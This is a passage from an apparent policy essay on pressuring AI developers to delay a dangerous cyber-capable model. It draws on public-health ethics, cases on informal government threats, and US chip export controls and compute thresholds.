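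Giubilini (2019), in *Antibiotic resistance as a tragedy of the commons*, relies on a duty of easy rescue, which holds that people who can prevent something very bad with little sacrifice ought to do so. Each use of antibiotics helps resistant bacteria spread, which makes the drugs less effective. An otherwise healthy person with a mild chest infection will recover without them, only a little later. Giubilini concludes that this person has a duty to go without antibiotics and that a government may use a tax to encourage this.

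The duty applies only if the sacrifice is small. Johnson (2024), in *Developing an Ethical Evaluation Framework for Coercive Antimicrobial Stewardship Policies*, notes that even a mild illness can be a heavy burden for someone who cares for others. In AI, the argument is most useful when applied to companies that did not create the danger. A cloud provider that could cut off an attacker while sacrificing almost nothing would have a duty to do so, even though it neither built nor released the model.

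Fairness can support pressure even when a single refusal makes no difference. If nearly everyone in a town has had a vaccine, one more refusal will probably infect nobody, but the person who refuses still benefits from protection that others provided. Giubilini concludes from this that people have a duty to do their share when the burden on them is small, and a duty to pay towards the cost of the problem if they don't. Suppose five developers each give up $100 million to delay similar models for a month, while a sixth releases at once and takes $80 million of their business. A charge of $180 million would remove the sixth developer's advantage.

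But a vaccination campaign can succeed despite a few refusals, whereas one release of open weights can end the delay for everyone. The other five would have given up their money for nothing, so fairness to them is a reason to prevent the release, not just to charge for it. Governments also have a practical reason to consider the people who comply. *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process* warns that mandates can undermine trust among the people they target, but also that a government may need them to keep the trust of the vaccinated majority.

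Another argument for coercion comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who in 1968 imagined herders sharing a pasture. Suppose there are ten, and each can add a cow that earns its owner 10 but does 20 of damage, shared equally by all ten. The owner gains 10 and loses 2, so everyone adds a cow and ends up 10 worse off. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". Any charge above 8 per cow would stop them all, and each herder has a good reason to vote for it.

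Amodei's call for compulsory waiting periods fits this pattern, because a developer that waits alone falls behind. But an agreement among developers would not be enough, since most of the harm from the hacking model would fall on outsiders. Hardin wanted the consent of a majority of the people affected, which for a danger this widespread means something like legislation. An official's private telephone call does not meet that condition, because nobody has agreed to it. Johnson adds that a commons argument for antibiotics needs global coordination. AI has the same problem while foreign developers remain outside the agreement.

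Finally, pressure still lets people opt out when officials did not foresee their situation. A developer might have a good reason to release a model early, for example if a hospital network urgently needs it to find security flaws in the network's software. If opting out takes effort, few will do it merely for convenience. Some US writers on vaccination, for example, have proposed that parents who want an exemption should first attend information sessions.

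Allowing opt-outs can make a measure less effective. *Assessing the impact of COVID-19 passes and mandates on disease transmission*, a review of 45 studies, cites research by McGarry and colleagues on US nursing homes. Staff vaccination rose by 5.4 percentage points in states with a strict mandate and by 2.2 points in states that let staff take tests instead. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the true gap may be smaller. Opt-outs are most useful where a government can tolerate some refusals, as with vaccines, and least useful where one refusal is enough to cause a disaster.

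### When to penalise and when to pay

In *Demandingness and Public Health Ethics*, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu combine several of these ideas into a rule. A government may penalise people for not doing their moral duty, and it owes them nothing for making them do it. When it needs more than duty requires, it should offer an incentive or, if it has to compel them, pay compensation.

They apply the rule to three cases. Vaccination is easy and benefits the person vaccinated, so a government may penalise refusal. Going without antibiotics can be painful and slightly risky, so the government should offer people something in return and accept that some will decline. Quarantine goes far beyond what duty requires, but a single infected person can start an outbreak, so the government must compel everyone to comply and compensate them. The compensation should grow with the gap between what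 the law requires and what duty already requires.

A government would find it hard to decide where duty ends. In the article on taxing antibiotics, Giubilini treats enduring a mild infection as an easy sacrifice. In the article with Savulescu, published the same month, he and Savulescu doubt that people have a duty to endure one. The same rule therefore supports a tax in one article and an incentive in the other. The articles mainly discuss different infections, but that explains only part of the disagreement.

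A developer asked to delay the hacking model resembles the person in quarantine. One release can be enough to cause a disaster, so an incentive the developer can turn down is too weak. How much the government owes the developer depends on how long a delay the developer has a duty to accept. In the earlier example of a corrective tax, two months of testing minimised everyone's combined losses and cost the developer $200 million in profit. Suppose the government wants a third month because hospitals have been slow to install repairs, and this would cost the developer another $100 million.

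The company seems to have a duty to accept the first two months of delay, even though $200 million is a large sacrifice. A duty not to endanger others is stricter than a duty to rescue them. A factory has to stop poisoning a river even if the filters use up its profit, and nobody owes it compensation. The third month is different because the hospitals could have moved faster. On this reading of the rule, the government may require all three months but should pay $100 million for the last one. Paying only for the delay that goes beyond their duty also limits the danger of rewarding companies for building risky models.

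Even if the tests showed that the model had been harmless all along, the developer would not be entitled to payment for the first two months, just as a driver who stops at a level crossing is owed nothing if no train comes. But the developer would have a good claim to compensation if officials kept the model back after it had passed the tests.

Incentives could also exploit small developers. Giubilini and Savulescu think the real danger of incentives is exploitation, which happens when people in desperate circumstances accept far too little for what they give up. A start-up about to run out of cash might accept $1 million for a delay that costs it $20 million. Giubilini and Savulescu would require a fair minimum payment, which seems right for AI developers too.

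### Buying a way out, and compulsion in disguise

A charge lets anyone who can afford it continue the behaviour it is meant to discourage. Giubilini accepts that under an antibiotics tax, rich patients would take antibiotics for mild infections and some poor patients would not. This inequality seems tolerable to Giubilini because mild infections are short and everyone would still get untaxed drugs for serious infections. A ban would treat everyone equally, but Giubilini calls it levelling down, since it would make the rich worse off and nobody better off.

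That reply is doubtful even for antibiotics, because each course that a rich patient skips may slow resistance a little. It fails completely for the hacking model, because stopping a rich developer protects everyone whose software the model could break into. The richest developers are also likely to have the most capable models, so a flat charge puts the least pressure on the developers who pose the most danger. A government can fix much of this by tying the charge to revenue or to expected harm.

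Giubilini also argues that even a tax that fails to deter people raises money for new drugs. A charge on early release could likewise pay for software repairs, but the money would arrive after the attackers had the model.

A more serious complaint is that pressure can amount to compulsion without looking like it. People under pressure from a health pass often disagree when a government says that nobody has to be vaccinated. In *Exploration of attitudes regarding uptake of COVID-19 vaccines among vaccine hesitant adults*, which draws on interviews in the UK, almost all participants saw passes as forcing people to be vaccinated. Mill made a similar point when he argued that a tax meant to discourage drinking is a prohibition for anyone who cannot afford the higher price. Officials may even prefer pressure because a prohibition would need a vote in parliament and give its targets a right of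 appeal.

Courts can judge a measure by its effect instead of its name. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the US Supreme Court considered a law that threatened to take away all of a state's federal Medicaid money unless it expanded the programme. That money made up more than a tenth of the average state's budget, and the Court found that the states had no real choice. In the same case, it upheld a charge on people without health insurance as a tax, partly because the charge was low enough that someone might reasonably choose to pay it. The Medicaid ruling protects states, not companies, but by similar reasoning, a charge that would bankrupt a developer should come with the same safeguards as a ban.

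### Whether pressure weakens willingness

People who would have helped freely may become unwilling once a government forces them to, an effect called crowding out. Schmelz (2020), in *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*, describes three ways this could happen. People may take enforcement as a sign that the government distrusts them, stop thinking about what is right and consider only the penalty, or resent losing control over their choices. *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism* adds that citizens may see an enforced rule as a sign of hierarchy and a recommendation as a sign that they belong to a community.

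When persuasion works, it avoids these effects. *Making the Public Protect Public Health*, a 2026 article in the Journal of Medical Ethics, describes a strategy of convincing people to take responsibility, so that they adopt the government's goals as their own. Smith, in *Bioethicists*, quotes that passage but opposes the article's wider case for preparing the public for mandates. Smith thinks misapplied coercion damages the community cohesion its supporters want to protect.

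In spring 2020, Schmelz asked 4,799 people in Germany how far they agreed to follow five measures, on a scale from 0 to 4. They rated each measure twice, once as a government recommendation and once as an enforced rule. Enforcement reduced agreement most for a contact-tracing app. About 51% of people chose 3 or 4 when the app was voluntary, but only 29% did when it was compulsory, and the share who did not agree at all rose from 22% to 41%. Enforcement also reduced agreement to vaccination and limits on social contact, but made no significant difference, on average, for travel limits or masks. People who distrusted the government disliked enforcement most.

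If agreement translated directly into use, a government that made the app compulsory would have to get 31% of the unwilling to use it just to match the voluntary result. Schmelz measured attitudes, not compliance, so the survey does not show whether enforcement could achieve this, but Schmelz cites other German evidence that most people would obey a compulsory mask rule. Stated willingness was still a good guide to uptake of the voluntary app. Some 36% of people fully agreed to use it, and within six weeks of its launch, downloads equalled about 37% of suitable phones.

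Pressure did better in studies of whether people actually got vaccinated. *The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake* (Oliu-Barton, Pradelski and colleagues, 2022) examined the passes that France, Germany and Italy announced in summer 2021. It used a model of how innovations spread to estimate how many people would have been vaccinated without the passes. By the end of 2021, the share of the population with at least one dose exceeded that estimate by 13.0 percentage points in France, 9.7 in Italy and 6.2 in Germany.

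The method cannot prove that the passes caused the whole increase, because something else might have changed at the same time. Oliu-Barton and colleagues therefore made a second comparison with a weighted average of countries that had no passes, and got consistent results up to the end of September. They also report estimates by Mills and Rüttenauer, who used a similar comparison over a shorter period, of 12.8 points for France, 6.6 for Italy and 2.5 for Germany. The German figure was too uncertain to rule out no effect. In the wider literature covered by *The barriers, facilitators and association of vaccine certificates on COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, 12 of 16 studies linked certificates with more vaccination or more willingness to be vaccinated.

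The passes worked less well on the people who most needed protection. Oliu-Barton and colleagues attribute 8.9 points to the pass among French people over 60, compared with 13.0 in the whole population. *COVID-19 Vaccination Rate under Different Political Incentive* found that the French pass convinced many young people but not most of the vulnerable people still unvaccinated. Exclusion from bars puts little pressure on people who rarely go to them. Similarly, officials who want to press an AI developer have to threaten something it values. A ban on government contracts, for example, will not move a company that sells only to consumers.

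People were also poor at predicting how they would respond to passes and payments. In a 2021 survey cited in *COVID-19 Health Passes*, 63% said certificates would have no influence on their decision about vaccination. In April 2021, Sprengholz, Henkel and Betsch asked 782 unvaccinated Germans whether they intended to get vaccinated (*Payments and freedoms*, 2022). Extra freedoms for vaccinated people made no difference to their answers, and payments made a significant difference only at €3,250 or more. Yet a few months later passes seem to have led millions of people to get vaccinated, and a much smaller payment increased vaccination in Sweden.

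Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues (2021), in *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, ran that Swedish trial with 8,286 people aged 18 to 49. They offered a randomly chosen group 200 kronor, about $24, to get vaccinated within 30 days, and checked the results against official records. The vaccination rate was 71.6% without the offer and 4.2 percentage points higher with it. Three nudges, such as asking people to list others who would benefit, raised the rate by 1.2 points on average, which could easily have been chance. Since everyone in the paid group who got vaccinated received the money, each additional vaccination cost about $430 in payments. A government that paid every developer to delay would likewise pay some that would have waited anyway.

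Cash also worked in a much poorer setting. *Financial incentives for COVID-19 vaccines in a rural low-resource setting* reports a trial in Ghana in which payments raised verified vaccination by 6.3 percentage points, and payments of 20 cedis were more effective than payments of 60.

Critics of such payments worry about what happens once they stop. Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2023), in *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*, followed up 5,019 of the Swedish participants. Those who had been offered money for a first dose were no less likely to take an unpaid second one. In surveys, they reported no less trust or sense of civic duty, and felt no more coerced. The results rule out even fairly small harms from a modest payment, but they provide little evidence about penalties.

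The evidence on penalties is much weaker. Rains and Richards reported in 2024 that US states with COVID-19 vaccine mandates had lower uptake of boosters and flu vaccines than states that banned such requirements, which would suggest serious crowding out. But their analysis adjusted for each state's COVID-19 vaccination rate, which the mandates may have changed. When Fitzgerald removed that adjustment in *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, take-up* (2024), uptake of both vaccines was higher in the mandate states. Fitzgerald does not conclude that mandates raised uptake, because the two groups of states differ in many other ways. *How Partisan Policies Can Shape Health Behaviors*, however, reports that executive orders banning proof-of-vaccine mandates increased vaccination.

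Stricter measures can still increase compliance after incentives have been tried. *State COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates and Uptake Among Health Care Workers* studied 16 US states that had already tried lotteries or other rewards. Mandates for health workers were associated with a further rise in vaccination of 2.9 to 6.0 percentage points, from a baseline between 84% and 88%.

None of these studies concerns AI developers, and crowding out may work differently in a company. A board deciding on a release is used to thinking about penalties. The company's safety researchers are more like Schmelz's respondents, since many of them probably work carefully because they believe in it. If officials treat every admission as grounds for a charge, managers may tell those researchers to consult lawyers before talking to the government. The pandemic evidence suggests that pressure can achieve a single visible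 act, such as a vaccination or a delayed release. It gives less reason to expect pressure to work where officials need continuing, willing cooperation that they cannot easily check.

### Government by threat

Unstated threats are the hardest kind of pressure to control. Suppose an official asks the developer to delay the hacking model for two months, at a cost of $200 million, while the same department is deciding whether to renew a $3 billion contract. If the developer sees a 10% chance of losing the contract by refusing, it expects refusal to cost $300 million, so it agrees. It would agree just as readily to a foolish or corrupt request, because the pressure comes from the contract, not the danger. Unlike the June 2026 order to Anthropic, such a request also leaves no formal decision for a court to review.

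The legal scholar Tim Wu defended informal threats by agencies in *Agency Threats* (2011) for industries that are changing quickly, where an agency does not yet understand the problem. A formal rule made at that stage may be wrong and hard to change, but a warning letter or a public statement can influence companies while the facts become clearer. Wu thinks informal threats are much harder to justify in a settled industry, where the agency knows enough to make a rule.

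Frontier AI changes quickly enough to meet Wu's condition, but the argument is much stronger for public warnings than for private ones. With a public warning, every developer learns what the agency expects, and outsiders have a chance to object. A private call does neither, and may lead one company to wait while its rivals carry on.

Critics call official pressure that bypasses formal powers "jawboning". In *Against Jawboning* (2015), the legal scholar Derek Bambauer objects to threats that officials make at or beyond the edge of their authority, and argues that internet intermediaries are especially vulnerable to them. That year a sheriff in Illinois wrote to Visa and Mastercard urging them to stop serving Backpage, a website that carried adverts for sex. Both companies did so, although he had no power to order it, and a federal appeals court barred him from making further threats. Officials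 could similarly pressure a website that hosts open-weight models to remove one, since the website would lose little by complying.

The US Supreme Court set a limit on such pressure in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, allegedly told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be lenient about unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups, especially the National Rifle Association. The Court held unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not use their power over a third party to punish or suppress views they dislike.

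The ruling would help a developer if officials wanted a model withdrawn because it criticised the government, but much less if they objected to its ability to break into computers. Proving a threat is difficult too. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month later, the Court dismissed a case about White House pressure on social media companies, largely because the plaintiffs could not show that this pressure had caused the restrictions on their posts. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

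In a real emergency, a telephone call from an official to the developer may be the only way to act fast enough. A government could allow such calls but require the official to confirm the request in writing within three days and to name the legal power available if the developer refuses. The request would lapse after two weeks unless a formal order replaced it. An official with no such power would have to say so, and the developer would then know it was free to refuse.

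### Pressure that outlasts the emergency

France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and extended it six times. The government ended it after two years, once parliament had moved several of the emergency powers into ordinary law. In the United States, every president since Jimmy Carter has renewed the national emergency that Carter declared over Iran in 1979.

Some emergency measures are temporary. When France introduced its health pass in 2021, people could show a negative test instead of proof of vaccination. The government began charging for many of these tests in October and removed the option for most purposes in January 2022, but it suspended the pass that March.

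A pass is probably easier to end than most forms of pressure, because millions of people have to show it and want to know when they can stop. An informal understanding between a ministry and a developer has no expiry date, and almost nobody knows about it. If a charge pays for software repairs, some of the companies that do the repairs will also defend it.

Officials cannot avoid the problems of coercion simply by leaving a power unused. According to *Convergence on Coercion*, France and Italy long had rules that excluded unvaccinated children from school and fined their parents, but rarely applied them. A sanction that is seldom used gives the public little protection and lets officials choose whom to punish.

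### Shared conditions and remaining disagreements

Writers who accept coercion in emergencies tend to attach similar conditions to it. The Siracusa Principles, which a group of international law experts drafted in 1984, let governments limit human rights only where the law provides for it, where the limit is necessary, and where people can challenge abuse. Emergency powers must end when the threat does. Childress and colleagues also require necessity and a public explanation. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Ethics tools for decision makers* asks for transparency and accountability, and for officials to consider the views of those affected. For the hacking model, the conditions might look like this:

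- Officials have good reason to expect that a plain request would fail.
- A statute authorises the charge or condition before anyone uses it.
- The pressure ends after 60 days unless officials produce new evidence.
- The government pays for any delay that goes beyond the developer's duty.
- An independent body hears the developer's objections within weeks and publishes its reasons.

Writers who agree on this list still disagree about coercion. Childress and colleagues put the burden of proof on whoever wants to coerce. Johnson prefers to treat coercion as neither right nor wrong in itself and to weigh liberty against effectiveness and fairness. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that a more coercive policy can be better than a milder one that works, if the milder one uses up scarce money and people have a duty to comply anyway. They also deny that a generous offer can be coercive, although Giubilini's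 ranking of vaccination policies assumed that it could.

The dispute over compensation involves the largest sums. Giubilini and Savulescu criticise Diego Silva and Maxwell Smith, who hold that the state must compensate people whenever it limits their rights or freedoms in a public health emergency. If that principle covered companies, the developer in the example would receive $300 million for its three-month delay. Under Giubilini and Savulescu's rule, it would receive $100 million, or nothing if its duty extended to the third month.

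## Whether the ranking fits controls on compute

Controls on compute can start before a dangerous model exists, because developers need a great many chips before they can train a frontier model. A government could use these controls to delay training of the hacking model, or to limit how many copies attackers can run after its release. The controls are also a useful test of the intervention ladder, since the United States has moved up and down it several times over chip sales to China.

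### Why governments can control compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) sets out the standard case for controls on compute. Training a large model is hard to hide because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. Chips are physical objects, so a government can keep them from a particular buyer, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to restrict. Officials can also count chips and measure their computing power. Finally, a government has few companies to deal with, because only a few design advanced chips, manufacture them or build the machines that print their circuits.

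Some of this has weakened since 2024. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). Companies can also rent computing time over the internet, which customs officers can't stop at a port as they can a shipment of chips. Dong reports in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026) that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trains models on US-based cloud services from Oracle.

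### A ladder for compute

The main measures run roughly from least to most restrictive:

| Rung | How it works | What officials need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reporting | Developers tell officials about large training runs | Whatever developers choose to disclose |
| Customer checks | Cloud providers find out who their customers are, and refuse or report some of them | Who owns and controls each customer |
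| Location verification | Signals or inspections confirm that a chip is where its buyer said it would be | Where each chip is |
| Charges | Developers pay a tax on chips or computing time | Sales records |
| Export licences | Sellers need permission to supply certain buyers abroad | The buyer, the chip and its intended use |
| Caps on training runs | No developer may use more than a set amount of compute to train a model | What every large data centre is computing |

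Voluntary reporting has the same weakness as the pledges of 2023 and 2024, since a developer with something to hide can leave it out.

Customer checks are now part of US law. A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, computing power above a set limit. That limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre can't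 or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before selling to it.

The rule also applies when companies use the rented chips to train models for a restricted company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). But it covers hardware exported or transferred abroad, so it seems to leave out chips that stay in the United States. Its legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and had supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to extend its powers.

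Location verification can rely on the speed of light. If a chip answers a signal from a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. That rules out mainland China. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying its answer, but making it seem closer would require copying the chip's secret key to another device.

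The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a check of this kind on exported chips within a year of becoming law. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the March version would accept "periodic" inspections, which a buyer could prepare for by moving chips. Surprise inspections would be better. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members would have to comply, has called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Buyers may object too. In 2025 China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about whether its H20 chips could be tracked and switched off remotely, according to Fortune (2025).

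Charges are simpler, but their effect depends on what a government taxes. A token tax applies to the text a model processes or produces for customers. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that this tax would largely miss the compute developers use for training, and considers a sales tax on data centre computing time instead. A sales tax would need an extra rule for developers that own their data centres, because they don't buy computing time.

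### How a training threshold works

A cap or a reporting duty needs a threshold, usually a number of computing operations. Officials can estimate a training run's total by multiplying the number of chips, the maximum speed of each chip, the fraction of that speed the chips reach, and the length of the run. For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, take about 145 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53.

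Lawmakers generally set compute thresholds close to what the largest recent models needed. The EU AI Act sets a lower one, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a threshold that rises over time so that it still covers only a few frontier systems.

More efficient training, by contrast, is a reason to lower the threshold. If the compute needed to reach a given ability halves each year, a level of hacking ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take only 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. If lawmakers had meanwhile raised the threshold to 10²⁷ to keep the number of regulated companies small, a developer could train the hacking model with an eightieth of that compute. A fixed threshold would miss the model too, while a falling one would cover more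 and more harmless models. *Position* (2026), an article in favour of token taxes, notes that efficiency would also reduce the revenue from a tax on computing operations, which would halve if a company halved the operations behind each answer.

Developers can also improve a model's results after training by letting it work longer on each problem or by running many copies that check one another. The extra compute this takes does not count towards a training threshold. Given a day for each program, a model just below the threshold might find more software flaws than a larger model that has to answer at once.

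Controls on chips do not have this gap, because running a model also takes chips. The US rule's limit of about 750 chips is far stricter than it needs to be to stop a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which would take 750 chips more than ten years at the speed in the earlier example. But if one copy of the hacking model needed eight chips, 750 could run more than 90 copies at once. A low limit therefore makes more sense for controlling the use of dangerous models than their training. It would still miss a small criminal group, which might need only a few copies.

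### Chip sales to China

US policy on selling AI chips to China has gone from a near-ban to allowing sales for a fee, and Congress is now close to making it stricter again.

| Date | Measure | Legal basis | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022, revised in 2023 | Sellers need licences for advanced chips, and officials presume they should refuse | Export control law | In force for the most advanced chips |
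| April 2025 | The government blocks Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip | Export control law | Reversed in August 2025 |
| August 2025 | The government agrees to allow H20 sales for 15% of the revenue | Unsettled when announced | A January 2026 licence rule now covers these chips |
| January 2026 | Officials consider sales of the stronger H200 case by case, and a 25% tariff applies | Export control law for the licences, a 1962 trade law for the tariff | In force, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
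| November 2026 | Exporters need a licence if data centres abroad will rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | Export control law, on a disputed reading | In force |
| December 2026 | Congressional leaders agree to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill | New statutes | Not yet law |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) says the first controls came in a rule it released on 7 October 2022. The August 2025 deal also covered a chip from Nvidia's rival AMD. Fortune described the deal that month as still theoretical because the Commerce Department had not worked out the legal details.

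The January 2026 licence rule permits sales only if the exporter shows that American customers will not have to wait for their orders and that the buyer will screen remote users (Federal Register, 2026). An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to US customers. The rule also limits chip performance, which excludes Nvidia's newest chips.

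The detour for testing lets the government collect the money. Factories in Taiwan make the chips, so sending them through a US laboratory makes them imports. The 25% import tariff exempts chips for US data centres, research, start-ups and almost every other domestic use. Importers can normally reclaim duty on goods they later export, but EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) reports that they cannot reclaim this tariff.

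The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) identifies three legal problems with raising money from chips on their way to China. The 1962 law lets the president "adjust" imports that threaten national security, but that power may not extend to raising money this way. Export control law forbids any fee in connection with a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The government can reply that it collects the money at import, and that a company could avoid the tariff by making its chips in the United States.

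Dong thinks the arrangement is plainly illegal. The Congressional Research Service is more cautious, partly because no court seems to have interpreted the ban on licence fees. The chip companies have little reason to seek a ruling, since they could lose their licences even if they won. This is a familiar problem with intermediate coercion, because a company under pressure may prefer a legally doubtful deal to a right it cannot safely use. Dong argues that rival chipmakers, cloud providers and some states could sue instead.

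A US licence makes a chip sale to China possible, but the Chinese government can still prevent it. In February 2026 Nvidia had a licence for a small number of H200s but had not yet earned anything from them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October. In November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. Beijing had been restricting imports to encourage Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

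Like the Chip Security Act, the other two bills would make US policy stricter. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of chip exports, and the Match Act would press US allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed gave it on 3 December. Both houses still have to pass the defence bill, and they have passed one every year for half a century.

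### Whether a fee is a milder ban

The Nuffield ladder ranks charges below prohibitions, but the principle of the least restrictive alternative applies only to measures that deal effectively with the same problem. If the ban is meant to limit the computing power of China's armed forces and AI developers, replacing it with a 25% fee is a milder way to do that only if the fee also limits that power.

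Suppose, with invented figures, that an H200 costs $30,000, a Chinese developer would pay up to $50,000 for it, and each sale does $25,000 of expected harm to US security. A corrective tax would equal the harm and raise the price to $55,000, so the developer would not buy. A 25% fee raises the price to at most $37,500, so the sale goes ahead. Dong expects Chinese buyers to accept the extra cost. The fee also doesn't vary with the buyer or the chip's intended use, although the harm depends on both.

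Success also means something different for each policy. A ban works best when no chips reach the buyer, but a fee would then raise nothing. Trump explained the 15% deal by saying he wanted Nvidia "to pay us as a country something". The Progressive Policy Institute warns that considering revenue in a security decision could lead the government to approve sales it should refuse.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the sales by saying they would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. This is a respectable argument, since a Chinese developer that builds on Nvidia's chips has less reason to help Huawei improve. But a fee works against this aim too, because it makes American chips more expensive. The Tax Policy Center expects it to encourage smuggling and the development of Chinese substitutes. The fee therefore seems to be a different policy, meant mainly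 to raise revenue.

The licence conditions are a better candidate for a milder ban. The performance ceiling, the limit of half of US shipments and the screening of remote users all restrict Chinese computing power while allowing some trade. The government could have kept them all without charging anything.

### Whether dearer compute makes AI safer

A general tax on compute, at home as well as abroad, would at least apply to the activity that creates the risk, but it might not reduce that risk. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) describe a model in which developers divide the compute they buy between performance, which helps them win a race, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. A higher price leads them to buy less for both purposes, so whether the risk falls depends on which reduction matters more.

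In the model, α measures how quickly safety improves with the compute used for it, β measures the same for performance, and θ measures how much harder a more capable model is to make safe. If a developer uses c times as much compute for both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by c^(α − θβ). If all developers are identical, a higher price for compute makes AI safer only if θ is greater than α/β.

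Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a tax leads a developer with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster to halve its compute for both purposes. If θ is 2, its odds of avoiding disaster rise from 4 to about 5.7, or 85%. If θ is 0.5, they fall to about 3.4, or 77%. Whether the tax helps or harms therefore depends on θ, which nobody has measured well for frontier models. A government can reduce this uncertainty by taxing compute for making models more capable and exempting compute for safety research, but it would then have to distinguish between the two uses.

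Rewarding careful developers with cheap compute is risky as well. Jensen and colleagues find in their model that a very large subsidy to one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because that developer can win the race while still being careful. A small subsidy can raise the risk by bringing the competitors closer together or by speeding up the one that receives it. Subsidising a developer that is only slightly more cautious than its rivals often reduces safety. The model leaves out other inputs, such as skilled researchers, and doesn't let companies enter or leave the race. But it gives a reason to doubt that a mild incentive will achieve part of what a strong one would, since the two can have opposite effects.

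### Few targets, but many ways around

A strict control on compute, such as a ban on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, has a clear advantage over strict controls on people. It would directly restrict only a few very large companies, and nobody's medical treatment or freedom of movement would depend on it. By Giubilini's criteria, that could make it less restrictive than a milder rule that affects thousands of cloud customers. A customer check limited to large orders has a similar advantage, because it doesn't apply to a student who rents one chip.

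The advantage shrinks once monitoring is taken into account. To enforce a tax, officials mostly need sales records. To enforce a cap, they need to know what large data centres are computing, which could expose customers' private work and developers' trade secrets. A cap on compute also leaves developers free to look for more efficient methods, so *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how inspectors could enforce limits on research under an international agreement. The agreement proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is meant to check researchers' work by non-invasive means. Even so, inspectors would be enforcing a rule about which ideas scientists may pursue, which is a much more serious restriction on those scientists than a tax on their employer's chips. A tax therefore belongs well below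 a cap that needs limits on research to support it.

Partial measures also move demand elsewhere. When the United States restricted chip shipments, Chinese companies could rent computing time abroad. The November rule restricts such rentals and adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Each step brings in more companies and countries that pose no danger themselves. A narrow control may therefore look mild at first but need a much broader one to work.

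In the Townhall column, a former member of Congress gives an earlier example. In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, which hurt the US industry. The column argues that chip controls are helping Huawei in the same way. This is probably partly right, but Huawei's growth in 2026 came after Washington had relaxed its policy on the H200 and while Beijing was restricting imports, so US controls cannot be the whole explanation.

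### When a rival is not bound

A cap in one country can fail even if every developer there obeys it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a foreign rival to the earlier model of the takeoff period. The rival starts six months behind and makes about 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, there is less and less left to learn, so the rival needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. This gives the leader a little room for caution. The common rule that reduced the leading country's risk to about 6% without a foreign rival would let the rival overtake after about 13.6 months.

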